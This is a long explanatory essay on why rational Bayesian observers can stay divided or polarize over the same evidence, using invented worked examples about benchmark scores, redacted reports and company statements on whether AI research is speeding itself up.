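Suppose, with invented numbers, that two analysts, Maya and Tom, both start at 50%, and two-thirds of the signals turn out to be yeses. Maya thinks benchmark scores follow the real pace of research, so she expects mostly yeses if progress is self-sustaining (f_S = 3p²) and mostly noes if it is ordinary (f_O = 3(1 − p)²). Tom thinks companies tune their models to benchmarks, so he expects about 80% yeses if progress is self-sustaining (f_S = 4p³) and about 60% if it is ordinary (f_O = 12p²(1 − p)).

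At a yes rate of 2/3, Maya's curves have heights of 4/3 and 1/3, so she finds the observed frequency four times as likely under self-acceleration as without it. Tom's curves have heights of 1.19 and 1.78, so he finds it two-thirds as likely. As signals accumulate, her odds of self-acceleration approach 4 to 1, or 80%, and his approach 2 to 3, or 40%. The last column of the table shows someone who is sure that the yes rates are 2/3 and 1/3.

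| Signals | Yeses | Maya | Tom | Sure of the rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 2 | 67% | 45% | 67% |
| 12 | 8 | 75% | 42% | 94% |
| 30 | 20 | 78% | 41% | 99.9% |
| 300 | 200 | 79.8% | 40.1% | over 99.99% |
| No end | two-thirds | 80% | 40% | 100% |

Maya and Tom do come to agree about the signals. After 300 of them, both give the next one a 67% chance of being a yes, and their forecasts differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem guarantees this kind of agreement because it covers predictions about the data. In *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World*, an earlier version of the work, Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2006) point out that people usually care about something other than predicting the signals. In the dispute over Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, the question was whether the weapons existed, not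 how often news reports would mention them.

Tom can still learn from the signals. If 90% of them were yeses, he would settle at 75% and Maya at 99%. His curves fix his response before any data arrive, so he differs from someone who thinks of benchmark tuning only after seeing a result he dislikes.

Sharing the same curves would not be enough to make people with different priors agree. Suppose the believer at 60% and the sceptic at 5% both adopt Maya's curves. However long they watch, the Bayes factor never exceeds 4, so the believer cannot rise above 86% or the sceptic above 17%.

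This kind of doubt can also make evidence less convincing as it accumulates. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of inspectors looking for a secret nuclear weapons programme. Radioactive residue at three sites would look like proof, but residue at every site in the country would make them suspect that their instruments were faulty. Likewise, if every model from every company set records on every test, some observers would suspect that the questions had leaked into the training data.

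### How little doubt is enough

Maya and Tom have a lot of doubt about the yes rates, since their curves cover every possible rate. But Acemoglu and colleagues prove that even people who are almost sure of the yes rates can end up far from agreement. For any set of known yes rates, the researchers can add a doubt as small as they like, shaped so that both people are nearly certain they will disagree substantially in the end.

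Suppose Maya is almost sure that the share of yes signals will be 70% under self-acceleration and 30% under ordinary progress, give or take a quarter of a percentage point. Tom's figures are 71% and 29%. Each also allows a tiny chance that the signals are worthless, in which case every share is equally likely under both hypotheses. If the share settles at 70%, Maya becomes nearly certain of self-acceleration. Tom, who expected 71% or 29%, concludes that the signals are worthless and returns to his prior. Before the signals begin, each is equally confident that they themselves will learn the truth and that the other will not.

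Bringing the expected rates closer together doesn't help the observers agree if each person's margin of error also shrinks enough that the two ranges never overlap. In a version where the priors are 1/3 and 2/3, each person should expect the final gap between their beliefs to average about 56 percentage points, up from 33 at the start.

But the gap shrinks before it grows. Telling a yes rate of 70% from one of 71% takes thousands of signals, and until then Maya and Tom interpret the data in almost the same way. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that this period of near-agreement grows without limit as the doubt shrinks. AI companies release a handful of flagship models a year, so a disagreement that depends on a one-point difference would take centuries to appear. Large differences about how the signals arise matter much sooner. In the first example, Maya and Tom were 33 points apart after 12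 signals.

### The tails of the doubt

The doubt in the 70% and 71% example has an unusual shape, with a narrow spike and a flat floor. For smoother curves, disagreement depends on how quickly plausibility falls in the tails, as rates get further from the one a person expects.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Maya and Tom have equal priors. Maya expects a yes rate of 60% if progress is self-accelerating and 40% if it is ordinary, while Tom expects 90% and 10%. The observed rate is 60%. Tom's expectation was off by 30 points if progress is self-accelerating and by 50 if it is ordinary. He has to judge how much less likely the 50-point error is than the 30-point one.

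If Tom's doubt follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve with a standard deviation of 20 points, an error of 50 points is 7.4 times less likely than one of 30, and he settles at 88%. With a standard deviation of 10 points, the larger error is about 3,000 times less likely, and he settles at 99.97%. The smaller his doubt, the more certain he becomes of the same answer as Maya. Suppose instead that the likelihood of an error falls with the square of its size. An error of 50 points is then (50/30)², or about 2.8, times less likely than one of 30. This ratio stays the same however small his doubt becomes, so Tom stays at 74% while Maya approaches certainty.

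Acemoglu and colleagues show that this contrast is general. If the doubts have tails that fall exponentially or faster, as in a normal distribution, the lasting disagreement vanishes as the doubts shrink. It remains if the two people expect different rates and the tails fall like a power of the distance, as in the Pareto distribution or Student's t-distribution. The size of the gap depends on how much the expected rates differ. If Tom had expected 65% rather than 90%, he would have settled at 96%.

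Slowly falling tails are common because they arise whenever people are unsure how large their errors could be. For example, a normal distribution becomes a t-distribution when its spread is unknown. Someone who thinks "I am probably within 10 points, but if companies are gaming the tests I could be wrong by any amount" has beliefs with tails of this kind.

### Limits of the result, and what calibration can do

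Acemoglu and colleagues prove that lasting disagreement is possible after any small doubt of the right shape, but not that it usually happens. Their model also omits much of what people know about AI. It treats the signals as repeated draws under fixed conditions, so their order carries no information. But order matters in the dispute over AI, which is largely about whether improvements are arriving faster than before. Observers can also compare different kinds of evidence, such as spending, staff time and results on private tests, which benchmark tuning would not all affect in the same way. People can still doubt how a trend arises, but they have more evidence than one long-run frequency.

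Observers will agree again if outside evidence about the signals narrows their doubt enough. In their 2006 paper, Acemoglu and colleagues show that two people will eventually agree if both are certain that yeses outnumber noes under self-acceleration and noes outnumber yeses under ordinary progress, even if they disagree about by how much. More generally, each person must be certain that no rate of yeses is possible under both hypotheses, and the two people must not place the dividing line between the hypotheses at very different rates.

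Gathering more data helps only if the new data bear on how the signals are produced. Suppose an auditor tested the same models on secret questions that no company could have trained for, and showed that tuning could never raise the yes rate above 50% under ordinary progress. Tom's f_O would be zero at 2/3, and further yeses would move him and Maya towards certainty. Even an audit that only persuaded Tom to adopt Maya's curves would raise him from 40% to 80% at once, which no number of further yeses at the same rate could do alone.

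### What each side assumes about the evidence on AI

Much of the argument over Anthropic's acceleration relies on four kinds of evidence. The conclusion a person draws from each depends on how they assume it is produced.

| Signal | Assumption that favours the self-acceleration view | Assumption that favours the ordinary-progress view |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores above trend | Scores rise faster because models are improving faster in general | Companies train on tasks like those in the tests, or the earlier trend was unusually slow |
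| Strong unreleased models | Companies hold back their best models, so public trends understate progress | Outsiders see internal models only when a company chooses to show them |
| Staff reports of uplift | Staff exaggerate by a similar factor each time, so a rise is real | Enthusiasm grows with each new model, so reports rise anyway |
| Redacted findings | The company removes whatever would show rivals how to go faster | The company would remove sensitive material whatever its pace |

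**Benchmark scores.** Infobae reports another of METR's caveats, that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually low, in which case a return to a normal pace would look like an acceleration. Someone who takes this seriously should expect a high yes rate for a while even if AI contributes nothing. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, lists the main caveats about METR's estimate but still considers the central finding significant. A reader who suspected heavy tuning could accept all of these caveats and conclude that it is not.

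**Unreleased models.** Mowshowitz thinks the internal models rule out a single jump at Mythos, but this holds only if they are a fair sample. The Indian Express names four unreleased models, three that finished training between July and October 2026 and one from 2022. If Anthropic also held back strong models in 2024 and 2025, and METR's trend line omits them, the earlier trend would start too low and the rise since then would look steeper than it was. The published accounts don't show whether such models existed.

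The reasons for holding a model back also affect how to interpret its scores. In August, Anthropic reported that an internal model called Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of whether it could substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, suggests the company might have kept it private because it was too dangerous, could have helped competitors, or was highly specialised for internal tasks. If it was specialised, its scores are weaker evidence of general progress than a released model's would be.

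Staff opinions are hard to interpret, so some analysts prefer to count code, but the counts depend on how people produce it. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, managers had told engineers to double their merged pull requests, so the count was likely to rise whatever AI contributed. Anthropic says it doesn't reward engineers for lines of code, which removes one motive for padding. It still called its own eightfold figure almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain, because the figure measures quantity and not quality. Kwa's corrections for this rest on his judgement of how the code came about, and someone with a different judgement would get a different uplift from the same count.

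**Redacted findings.** Someone who accepts McCandlish's explanation, that the missing evidence would help other developers go faster, should treat the redactions as a modest sign of acceleration, since a company with no speedup would have nothing of that kind to hide. But someone who thinks companies always protect commercial secrets should learn almost nothing from them. The redactions could have distorted METR's message only to a limited extent, because the agreement let METR freely share its highest-level conclusions.

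Mowshowitz says METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. If so, what they saw at Anthropic raised their estimate, and readers can infer that the hidden evidence pointed towards acceleration on balance. Readers can't infer from this how strongly it did, and reading the full report might not settle the matter, since even the researchers who saw the evidence were unsure how to interpret it.

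### Statements by the companies

A company's announcements are also signals, and their value depends on why the company makes them. One reason for doubt, given in the 2006 paper, is that other people may be trying to manipulate the observer's beliefs. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in the autumn of 2026, so readers had reason to ask whether it gained from appearing to accelerate.

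METR judged that Anthropic's public report in August understated the acceleration, and thought it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early-warning threshold by mid-July. An observer who assumed that Anthropic always overstates its progress would have misread the report.

On 10 November, Anthropic told investors in a filing that it had met a safety threshold for AI-assisted research doubling the pace of capability improvement. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, the company's documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 had said that this model did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. Both statements can be true, as Zinner says. But an observer who treats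 the filing as a new measurement of AI's effect on research is mistaking a forecast for data, and may be counting again the internal trend that METR had already reported.

Claims about slowing down raise the same difficulty. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects to Anthropic's announcement, eleven days after its shares began trading, that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Nobody outside the company had seen the original date, so outsiders couldn't check the delay. The author still believes that Anthropic postponed something, because the company had already mentioned a delay in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. That risk gives even a distrustful reader grounds to think the company would be unlikely to make the claim if it were untrue, although it doesn't confirm the dates.

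## Can the same evidence push rational people further apart?

Maya and Tom both started at 50%, watched the same signals and moved in opposite directions. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) found something similar in a classic study. They gave the same mixed research findings to people who believed that the death penalty deters murder and people who doubted it, and both groups became surer of what they already thought. Many scholars have taken this kind of polarization as proof of bias.

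In the simplest case, two people with the same Bayes factor, like the believer and the sceptic, must both raise their probabilities or both lower them under Bayes' rule, though the gap between them can grow. Baliga, Hanany and Klibanoff proved a more general version of this in 2013.

Their result doesn't apply when the meaning of the evidence depends on a side question that the two people answer differently. Danenberg (2026), in *Bayesian Polarization*, credits Andreoni and Mylovanov (2012) with a simple example and an experiment, and Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) with further examples. Benoît and Dubra (2019), in *Apparent Bias*, worked out which kinds of evidence can push rational people further apart.

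### How a side question splits two people

Suppose a company claims that AI has sped up its research but hides the evidence. The side question is why companies hide evidence. They may be protecting methods that do speed up research, or covering up weak evidence. The table gives the probability that the company hides its evidence in each case. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Motive for hiding | Speedup is real | Speedup is not real |
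|---|---|---|
| To protect real recipes | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| To cover up weak evidence | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Nora and Sam both start at 50% on whether the speedup is real. Nora gives the first motive a 90% chance, and Sam gives it 10%. For Nora, the probability that the company hides its evidence is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 if the speedup is real, and 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.24 if it is not. Her Bayes factor is about 3.1, so she moves up to 76%. For Sam, the corresponding probabilities are 0.26 and 0.56. His Bayes factor is about 0.46, so he moves down to 32%. Neither made a mistake in updating on the evidence.

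Now suppose the company publishes more reports and hides the evidence each time. Its motive stays the same, and each decision to hide is otherwise independent of the others.

| Reports with hidden evidence | Nora | Sam |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 76% | 32% |
| 2 | 89% | 23% |
| 3 | 94% | 23% |
| 10 | 99% | 66% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 97% |

The gap grows to about 70 points before it closes. Sam eventually changes his mind because the company hides its evidence in every report. That fits a company with real recipes, which would hide its evidence 80% of the time, better than a company that covers up weak evidence, which would hide it at most 60% of the time. If the company had hidden its evidence in only one report in five, Nora and Sam would never have agreed. That rate is equally likely if the speedup is real and the company covers up weak evidence, or if the speedup is not real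 and the company protects recipes. Nora would have ended at 10% and Sam at 90%, a permanent disagreement like those Acemoglu and colleagues describe.

### Why whole camps move apart

Experiments on polarization find that people who already lean towards a claim tend to move further towards it, and people who lean against it tend to move further away. A side question can explain why an occasional pair like Nora and Sam moves apart, but it doesn't explain this wider pattern by itself. If people's answers to the side question were unrelated to their views on the main one, some pairs would move apart and others closer, and the camps as a whole would stay where they were.

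Benoît and Dubra argue that earlier evidence creates the link between trusting the company and believing in the speedup. Nora and Sam began with the same view on the speedup, but after the first report, the one who trusted the company's motives believed in it and the other didn't. The second report then moved each of them further the way they already leaned. People divide like this when new evidence resembles the old and its meaning depends on the same side question.

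The main example concerns the death penalty, which, if it deters murder, reverses one in ten rises in the murder rate. People also disagree about why places adopt it. If places adopt it for unrelated political reasons, murder would otherwise have risen in one in ten of them. If they adopt it because murder is about to rise, murder would otherwise have risen in eight in ten. A study then finds that murder rose in one place with the death penalty and fell in another. Someone who thinks places adopt it because murder is about to rise expected rises, so they give the fall more weight and become more confident that the death penalty deters murder. Someone who thinks places adopt it for political reasons expected falls, so they give the rise more weight and become less confident.

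Suppose one person gives the first explanation a 17.1% chance, another gives it 1.3%, and both start out 50% confident that the death penalty deters murder. The study moves them to 50.1% and 47.9%. A second study with the same mixed result moves them to 53.0% and 46.2%. This second study raises the confidence of everyone who was above 48.5% and lowers that of everyone who was below it. The shifts are small, but they split the population without anyone favouring their own side.

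Benoît and Dubra also draw conclusions about two patterns that others have often taken as signs of bias. Experts who know the same evidence but still disagree are especially prone to polarization, because that evidence has already sorted them by how they interpret it. People with the strongest opinions also polarize most. But unfamiliar evidence should not drive camps apart, because its meaning depends on a different side question. Sam's suspicion of company motives doesn't predict how he would interpret, for example, a study of how easily researchers' labour can replace chips.

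In Benoît and Dubra's model, people start with a common prior and differ only in their private information, so their beliefs eventually converge, though the population can keep polarizing before they do. The model shows that unbiased people could have produced the experimental results, but it doesn't rule out that the subjects were biased.

### Moving apart on every question at once

Danenberg shows that two Bayesians can move apart on every question under discussion, even without a side issue that they are not really arguing about. Suppose the believer and the sceptic are considering two claims, that AI caused most of the recent speedup and that the speedup would survive a freeze in outside inputs. They then learn that the claims are either both true or both false, with no hint of which. The table applies the probabilities from Danenberg's example to these claims.

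| | Sceptic before | Sceptic after | Believer before | Believer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both claims true | 12.5% | 25% | 37.5% | 75% |
| Only one claim true | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Neither claim true | 37.5% | 75% | 12.5% | 25% |
| Each claim taken separately | 37.5% | 25% | 62.5% | 75% |

The evidence rules out the cases where only one of the two claims is true, so each person favours whichever remaining case they already thought more likely. The sceptic becomes more doubtful of both claims and the believer more confident of both. This split can last even with endless data if the data never distinguish the case where both claims are true from the case where neither is.

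Danenberg also proves that there are limits to this. No single piece of evidence can push two Bayesians apart on each claim, on whether both are true and on whether at least one is true, all at the same time. In the table, the probability that both claims are true rose from 12.5% to 25% for the sceptic and from 37.5% to 75% for the believer. The probability that at least one is true fell from 62.5% to 25% for the sceptic and from 87.5% to 75% for the believer. Different evidence could push two Bayesians apart on each claim and on whether both are true, but an endless run of data could not leave them divided in this way. Asking two camps about combinations of claims as well as single ones could therefore help show whether they had polarized for reasons like these.

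### Can people see their own polarization coming?

Before the company decided whether to hide its evidence, Nora could not have predicted which way her opinion would move. She gave hiding a 49% chance, which would take her up to 76%, and publishing a 51% chance. On these figures, the mere decision to publish would take her down to about 25%, before she had read anything. The average of the two outcomes, weighted by their chances, is 50%, where she started. The same is true for Sam, whose average is also 50%. Every standard Bayesian obeys this rule, which philosophers call Reflection:

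P(q) = E[P̃(q)]

P(q) is a person's probability for a claim q now, P̃(q) is the probability it will be rational for them to have after the evidence arrives, and E is the average they now expect. If Nora expected the evidence to raise her probability on average, she should already have raised it.

The philosopher Kevin Dorst thinks that people can often predict which way their opinions will shift, and that such shifts are often rational. *Rational Polarization* (Dorst 2023) gives the example of G. A. Cohen, who in 1961 was choosing between Harvard and Oxford for graduate school. Cohen had no opinion about a disputed distinction in the philosophy of language, but he knew that most Oxford students accepted it and most Harvard students didn't. Once he had chosen Oxford, he could predict that he would come to accept the distinction, although his choice was no evidence that it was sound. Similarly,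 two graduates with no view on whether AI research is accelerating itself might expect to hold opposite views after five years if one joined an AI company and the other an economics department.

Standard Bayesian models allow people who have seen different evidence to end up with different beliefs, but they don't allow anyone to predict which way their own beliefs will change. Dorst traces this restriction to an assumption he calls No Ambiguity, that a rational person is always certain what the rational opinion is. He rejects it because evidence can be hard to interpret, and a sensible person can doubt whether they have interpreted it correctly. He calls such evidence ambiguous.

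Dorst replaces the assumption with a test of whether evidence is worth having. A change of opinion can be rational if, beforehand, the person expects their later self to make decisions at least as good as their present self would, whatever the decision. On his definitions, this is the same as expecting to become more accurate, and it also protects the person from a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss. He proves that if No Ambiguity holds, passing this test is equivalent to obeying Reflection. Without No Ambiguity, a person can pass the test and still expect their opinion to move in a particular direction.

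### The word-search experiment

Dorst's main example is a word puzzle. Haley sees a string of letters with gaps, such as P_A_ET, and has seven seconds to judge whether some English word fits. A fair coin toss determined this beforehand, so a word fits if the coin landed heads and none fits if it landed tails. If Haley finds "planet", she knows she should be certain of heads. If she finds nothing, she may have missed an obvious word, so she doesn't know how confident to be.

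Suppose Haley finds a word in half of the strings that have one. A standard Bayesian who found nothing would always lower the probability of heads to one third. In Dorst's model, a string with a solution also looks slightly more like a word, and Haley can respond to this hint without being sure she has noticed it.

| What happens | Chance | Standard Bayesian's probability of heads | Rational probability in Dorst's model |
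|---|---|---|---|
| Haley finds a word | 1/4 | 100% | 100% |
| A word exists, but she misses it | 1/4 | 33% | 67% |
| No word exists | 1/2 | 33% | 33% |
| Average | | 50% | 58% |

In Dorst's model, Haley is never less accurate than the standard Bayesian, and she is more accurate when she misses a word. But she can expect her probability of heads to rise from 50% to 58% on average, which breaks Reflection. Thomas, whose puzzles have a solution only when the coin lands tails, can expect his to fall.

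Dorst tested this in an experiment with four coin tosses per person. Some people saw solvable puzzles after heads, and others saw them after tails. On average, the first group put the probability of heads at 57.7% and the second group put it at 36.3%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was about 16 to 27 percentage points.

Other participants saw marbles drawn from urns instead of word puzzles. A black marble settled which urn Dorst was holding, while a red one was only weak evidence, but either way people could work out what to believe. These participants polarized much less. People might have moved apart in the word puzzles simply by reacting too little to weak evidence, but the marbles also provided weak evidence, without the ambiguity.

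The experiment shows that Dorst could predict how people would split, but he acknowledges it doesn't show that they could have predicted this themselves. It also doesn't show that their answers were rational, because some participants may have been poor at allowing for words they had missed.

### From one puzzle to a worldview

A shift from 50% to 58% is small, but it adds up over many puzzles. If Haley's average probability of heads rises to 58% over hundreds of independent tosses, she must become nearly certain that more than half of the coins landed heads. She was 50% confident of that at the start, and she could have predicted that she would become nearly certain.

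Dorst's main theorem is that Haley can expect each step towards this result to make her more accurate about how the coins landed, even though the whole series predictably makes her arbitrarily confident. This happens because she forgets each string after judging it. She keeps her opinion about the toss but loses the details that made her doubt it, so she treats the opinion as settled when the next puzzle arrives. Thomas becomes equally sure of the opposite. They could narrow the gap by telling each other which words they had found, but neither can remember or recount them all.

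Dorst argues that people who examine research are in the same position. They spend more time looking for flaws in studies that contradict their views, partly because they are better at finding flaws there. He told MIT News that finding a flaw gives clear evidence against a study, while finding none can leave people unsure what to make of it. In his simulations, agents always examined the study they expected to learn the most from, but they differed in which flaws they could spot, and their opinions moved steadily apart.

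### Are Dorst's agents rational?

A standard Bayesian will say that Haley has made a mistake. Failing to find a word and feeling that the string looks like a word are both observations. If she had assigned probabilities to them in advance, she would know what to believe after each one, and Reflection would hold. On this view, ambiguity is just a limit of human memory and calculation. Dorst replies that the objection assumes that people who can respond to a difference can always detect it with certainty. Haley's opinions obey the laws of probability at every moment, and he sees nothing in the usual arguments for Bayesianism that requires her to know exactly what she has learned.

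The other objection is that someone could exploit her. Haley's average probability of tails after a puzzle is 42%, so someone might offer her 42 cents before the puzzle for a ticket that pays $1 on tails. She can sensibly refuse, because the ticket is worth 50 cents to her now, and she will later price it lowest when tails is false. This fits Dorst's proof that nobody can make a Dutch book against her.

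But a trader could instead wait until after each puzzle and buy the ticket at the price Haley then thought fair. He would pay 42 cents on average for tickets worth 50 cents on average. Dorst's guarantee doesn't cover this, because it concerns only sure losses on bets with fixed terms. Here the price depends on Haley's opinion, and the trader sometimes loses. Haley could foresee her average loss and would still agree to each sale. The charge that Dorst's agents can be exploited is therefore partly right, even for a single puzzle.

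For the longer series, Dorst has to make a further concession. He shows that if Haley had to expect every step to improve her accuracy about everything, she could not predict that she would become confident. He therefore requires only that she expect each step to improve her accuracy on the questions she should care about. He defends this by pointing out that anyone who might forget anything, even last Tuesday's lunch, already fails the stricter test. That defence is reasonable for trivial details but less convincing here, because Haley forgets exactly the details that would remind her to doubt her opinions. Dorst suspects that predictable polarization would disappear if she also had to become more accurate about which opinions were rational.

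Dorst's theory is best read as showing that people with limited memory can drift apart while acting sensibly at each step. It gives less support to the claim that nothing has gone wrong by the end. Dorst is similarly cautious about politics, claiming only that polarization might be rational and that, if it were, it would look much as it does now.

### Ranges of probability

Economists and statisticians often use "ambiguity" differently. They represent the beliefs of someone who can't settle on one probability as a set of probabilities, such as all those from 10% to 90%, and apply Bayes' rule to each one.

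Suppose Ruth puts the probability that the company's speedup is real at exactly 50%, but can only place the chance that it hides things to protect real recipes somewhere between Sam's 10% and Nora's 90%. If the company hides its evidence, her probability of a real speedup widens to a range of 32% to 76%. If it publishes, the range is about 25% to 63%. Either way, her probability becomes less precise. Statisticians call this dilation, and Seidenfeld and Wasserman analysed it in 1993.

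Haley, by contrast, has a single probability at every moment and doubts whether it is the right one. She can expect her opinion to move in a particular direction, whereas Ruth can expect only that her range will widen. Ruth may also prefer not to learn what the company did. If she judges every bet by the least favourable number in her range, a ticket that pays $1 if the speedup is real is worth 50 cents to her today but at most 32 cents after she finds out. Dorst objects to models like Ruth's because they either make evidence harmful in this way or behave like standard Bayesianism and so obey Reflection.

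Many careful readers of METR's redacted assessment are well described as holding a range of estimates, which explains why more reports could leave them more puzzled. But people with wide, overlapping ranges haven't come to hold opposing views, and ranges don't explain why Naam and Davidson are each fairly confident.

### Which explanation fits the dispute over AI?

The explanation based on disagreement over side questions, such as companies' motives, fits this dispute best. Companies produce most of the evidence, so its meaning depends on how they choose what to show, and people on both sides have been reading the same kinds of company evidence for years. Benoît and Dubra expect experts to split under these conditions. The explanation needs no unusual theory of rationality, and researchers could test it by asking people about companies' motives before the next report appears.

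Danenberg's mechanism fits less well, because the main claims about AI need not be all true or all false. Naam accepted in November that Anthropic had sped up but denied that the speedup would sustain itself, which is one of the mixed cases that Danenberg's evidence would rule out.

Dorst's account is more useful for explaining how people arrived at their different priors than how one report changes them. An engineer who works with coding agents every day gets practice at spotting flaws in pessimistic studies, as an economist who has studied past technologies does with optimistic ones. After some years, neither could list everything that had shaped their view. But this is a guess, since nobody has tested the theory on people who follow AI, and the best direct evidence for it comes from word puzzles.

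It is also unclear how much, if at all, the two sides have polarized. Naam's concession brought him closer to his opponents on the pace of progress.

If side questions are the main cause, evidence about companies' motives could stop the two sides from moving apart without making them agree. In the invented example, anyone who gives the protective motive more than a 40% chance becomes more confident of a real speedup when the company hides evidence. METR found that Anthropic's public report in August understated its acceleration, which suggests that Anthropic was not covering up weak evidence then. If this finding had raised Sam's estimate of the protective motive from 10% to 50% before the company in the example hid anything, his probability of a real speedup would have risen to 56% instead of falling to 32%. He and Nora would still have disagreed, but they would have moved in the same direction.

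## What if every model of AI progress in use is wrong?

Nora and Sam disagreed about why companies hide evidence, but each gave the right motive some probability, so further reports could correct their beliefs. Analysts of AI progress lack that safeguard if none of their growth models describes what is really happening, because they then give the truth zero probability. Statisticians call a set of hypotheses that excludes the truth a misspecified model. AI research could easily follow a path that neither side has modelled, and the theory of misspecified models describes what people would then come to believe.

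### The closest wrong answer

In 1966 the statistician Robert Berk showed that when someone follows Bayes' rule with a misspecified model, their probability concentrates on whichever of the model's hypotheses is closest to the truth, often until they are almost certain of it. *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2026) shows that the probability of hypotheses further from the truth shrinks exponentially as observations accumulate.

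"Closest" has an exact meaning here. If a coin really lands heads with probability q, its distance from a hypothesis of θ is

distance = q × ln(q / θ) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q) / (1 − θ))

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average log Bayes factor from one toss in favour of the truth over the hypothesis. It is zero only when θ equals q.

Suppose a coin is fair, and a learner considers only two possibilities, that it lands heads 30% of the time or 75% of the time. The distances are

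- to 0.3: 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.3) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.7) = 0.087
- to 0.75: 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.75) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.25) = 0.144

Both hypotheses fit the tosses worse than the truth does, but the learner isn't considering the truth and can only compare the two hypotheses with each other. The natural logarithm of the odds in favour of 30% grows by an average of 0.144 − 0.087 = 0.057 per toss. If the learner starts at even odds and 50 of the first 100 tosses are heads, the odds for 30% reach 289 to 1. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses they are about 4 × 10²⁴ to 1, so the learner is almost certain that a fair coin lands heads only 30% of the time.

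Luck matters early on. Replacing one tail with a head cuts the odds for 30% by a factor of 7, so 56 heads in the first 100 tosses would make the learner more than 400 to 1 confident of 75%. The evidence favors 75% only when more than about 53% of the tosses are heads. With more tosses, the share of heads settles close to a half, and the learner ends up favoring 30%.

Berk also found a case in which the learner never settles. If the learner considers only a 25% and a 75% chance of heads, a fair coin is equally far from both. Each head triples the odds for 75%, and each tail divides them by three. After 100 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about eight, which makes the learner roughly 6,600 to 1 confident of one hypothesis. Which one it favors depends on chance, and its opinion will swing between the two forever.

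The usual theorems about learning assume that the learner's model is correct, as *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) explains, so they don't cover the case where every model in use is wrong.

### One set of tosses, two certainties

A second learner watches the same fair coin but considers only 25% and 60%. The distance to 60% is just 0.020, so this learner moves towards 60%. In the table, both learners start at even odds and exactly half the tosses are heads.

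| Tosses | First learner's probability for 30% | Second learner's probability for 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 64% | 77% |
| 20 | 76% | 92% |
| 50 | 94% | 99.8% |
| 100 | 99.7% | over 99.99% |

One learner becomes sure that the coin favours tails and the other that it favours heads, and further tosses only make both more confident. Maya and Tom disagreed about self-acceleration but came to agree on how likely the next signal was to be a yes. The two learners, by contrast, will always differ by 30 points about the next toss. If both had considered only 30% and 75%, they would have agreed on a wrong answer.

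Suppose two analysts study the same chart of AI progress. One uses only models that attribute any speedup to staff and chips, and the other uses only models that attribute it to AI. If both causes are at work, both analysts are wrong, but each can still find parameter values that fit the chart fairly well and become confident in them. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) uses the word "narratives" for rival explanations of why a model fits the data as well as it can.

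### When beliefs affect the data

An AI company's beliefs affect how much research it assigns to AI, and therefore how much it can learn about AI's ability to do research, whereas people's beliefs about a coin don't affect how it lands.

*Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) studies games in which each player's beliefs are correct about everything that happens but may be wrong about what would happen after moves that nobody makes. If players act sensibly on these beliefs, they never see anything that contradicts them, so the same play can repeat indefinitely.

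Suppose, with invented numbers, that a research director thinks AI agents would succeed at 10% of open-ended projects, when the true figure is 50%. Delegation is worthwhile only if at least 30% succeed, so she delegates nothing. Her forecasts about her human researchers are accurate, but she never tests her forecast about the agents. She hasn't ruled out 50%. If she holds her 10% estimate as firmly as if she had seen one success in ten projects, five successes in ten trials would raise it to 6 in 20, or 30%, and she would begin to delegate. But she expects nine in ten trials to fail, so they look like a waste of money.

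A director with a misspecified model has a worse problem, because even the results she does see can point her to a false theory. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) combines Berk's result with the idea that people's actions produce their data. In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, people do what is best given their beliefs, and they believe whichever hypothesis on their list best fits the data their own actions produce.

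In an example from Esponda and Pouzo (2026), a monopolist can charge 2 or 10. He sells 34 units at the low price and 2 at the high one, for revenue of 68 or 20, so he should always charge 2. But he underestimates how steeply demand falls. When he charges 2, the demand line that best fits his sales leads him to expect 10 sales at the high price, for revenue of 100. When he charges 10, he sells only 2 units, and the line that now fits best leads him to return to the low price. He never settles on the right price, and in equilibrium he charges the high one in one period out of 36.

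### Learning that makes things worse

Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2018), in *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning*, studied how people learn about one thing while holding a false belief about another that they never revise. Their learner overrates his own ability. When results disappoint him, he blames another factor, such as a teammate's ability, and delegates less. This lowers the results further, so he blames the teammate even more.

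The same thing could happen to a research director who overrates her human team. Suppose that

output = team's skill + AI's skill − ½ × (gap between the level of delegation and AI's skill)

The best level of delegation therefore equals AI's skill. In an invented example, the team and AI both have a skill of 50. The director starts with the right estimate of AI but is certain that her team's skill is 60. She delegates at a level of 50 and expects an output of 110, but gets 100. To explain the shortfall, she lowers her estimate of AI to 43.3, because 60 + 43.3 − ½ × 6.7 = 100. She then reduces delegation to match. In the table, which uses the same numbers, she keeps each level of delegation long enough to learn what she can from it.

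| Stage | Delegation | Actual output | Her new estimate of AI's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 100 | 43.3 |
| 2 | 43.3 | 96.7 | 38.9 |
| 3 | 38.9 | 94.4 | 35.9 |
| In the end | 30 | 90 | 30 |

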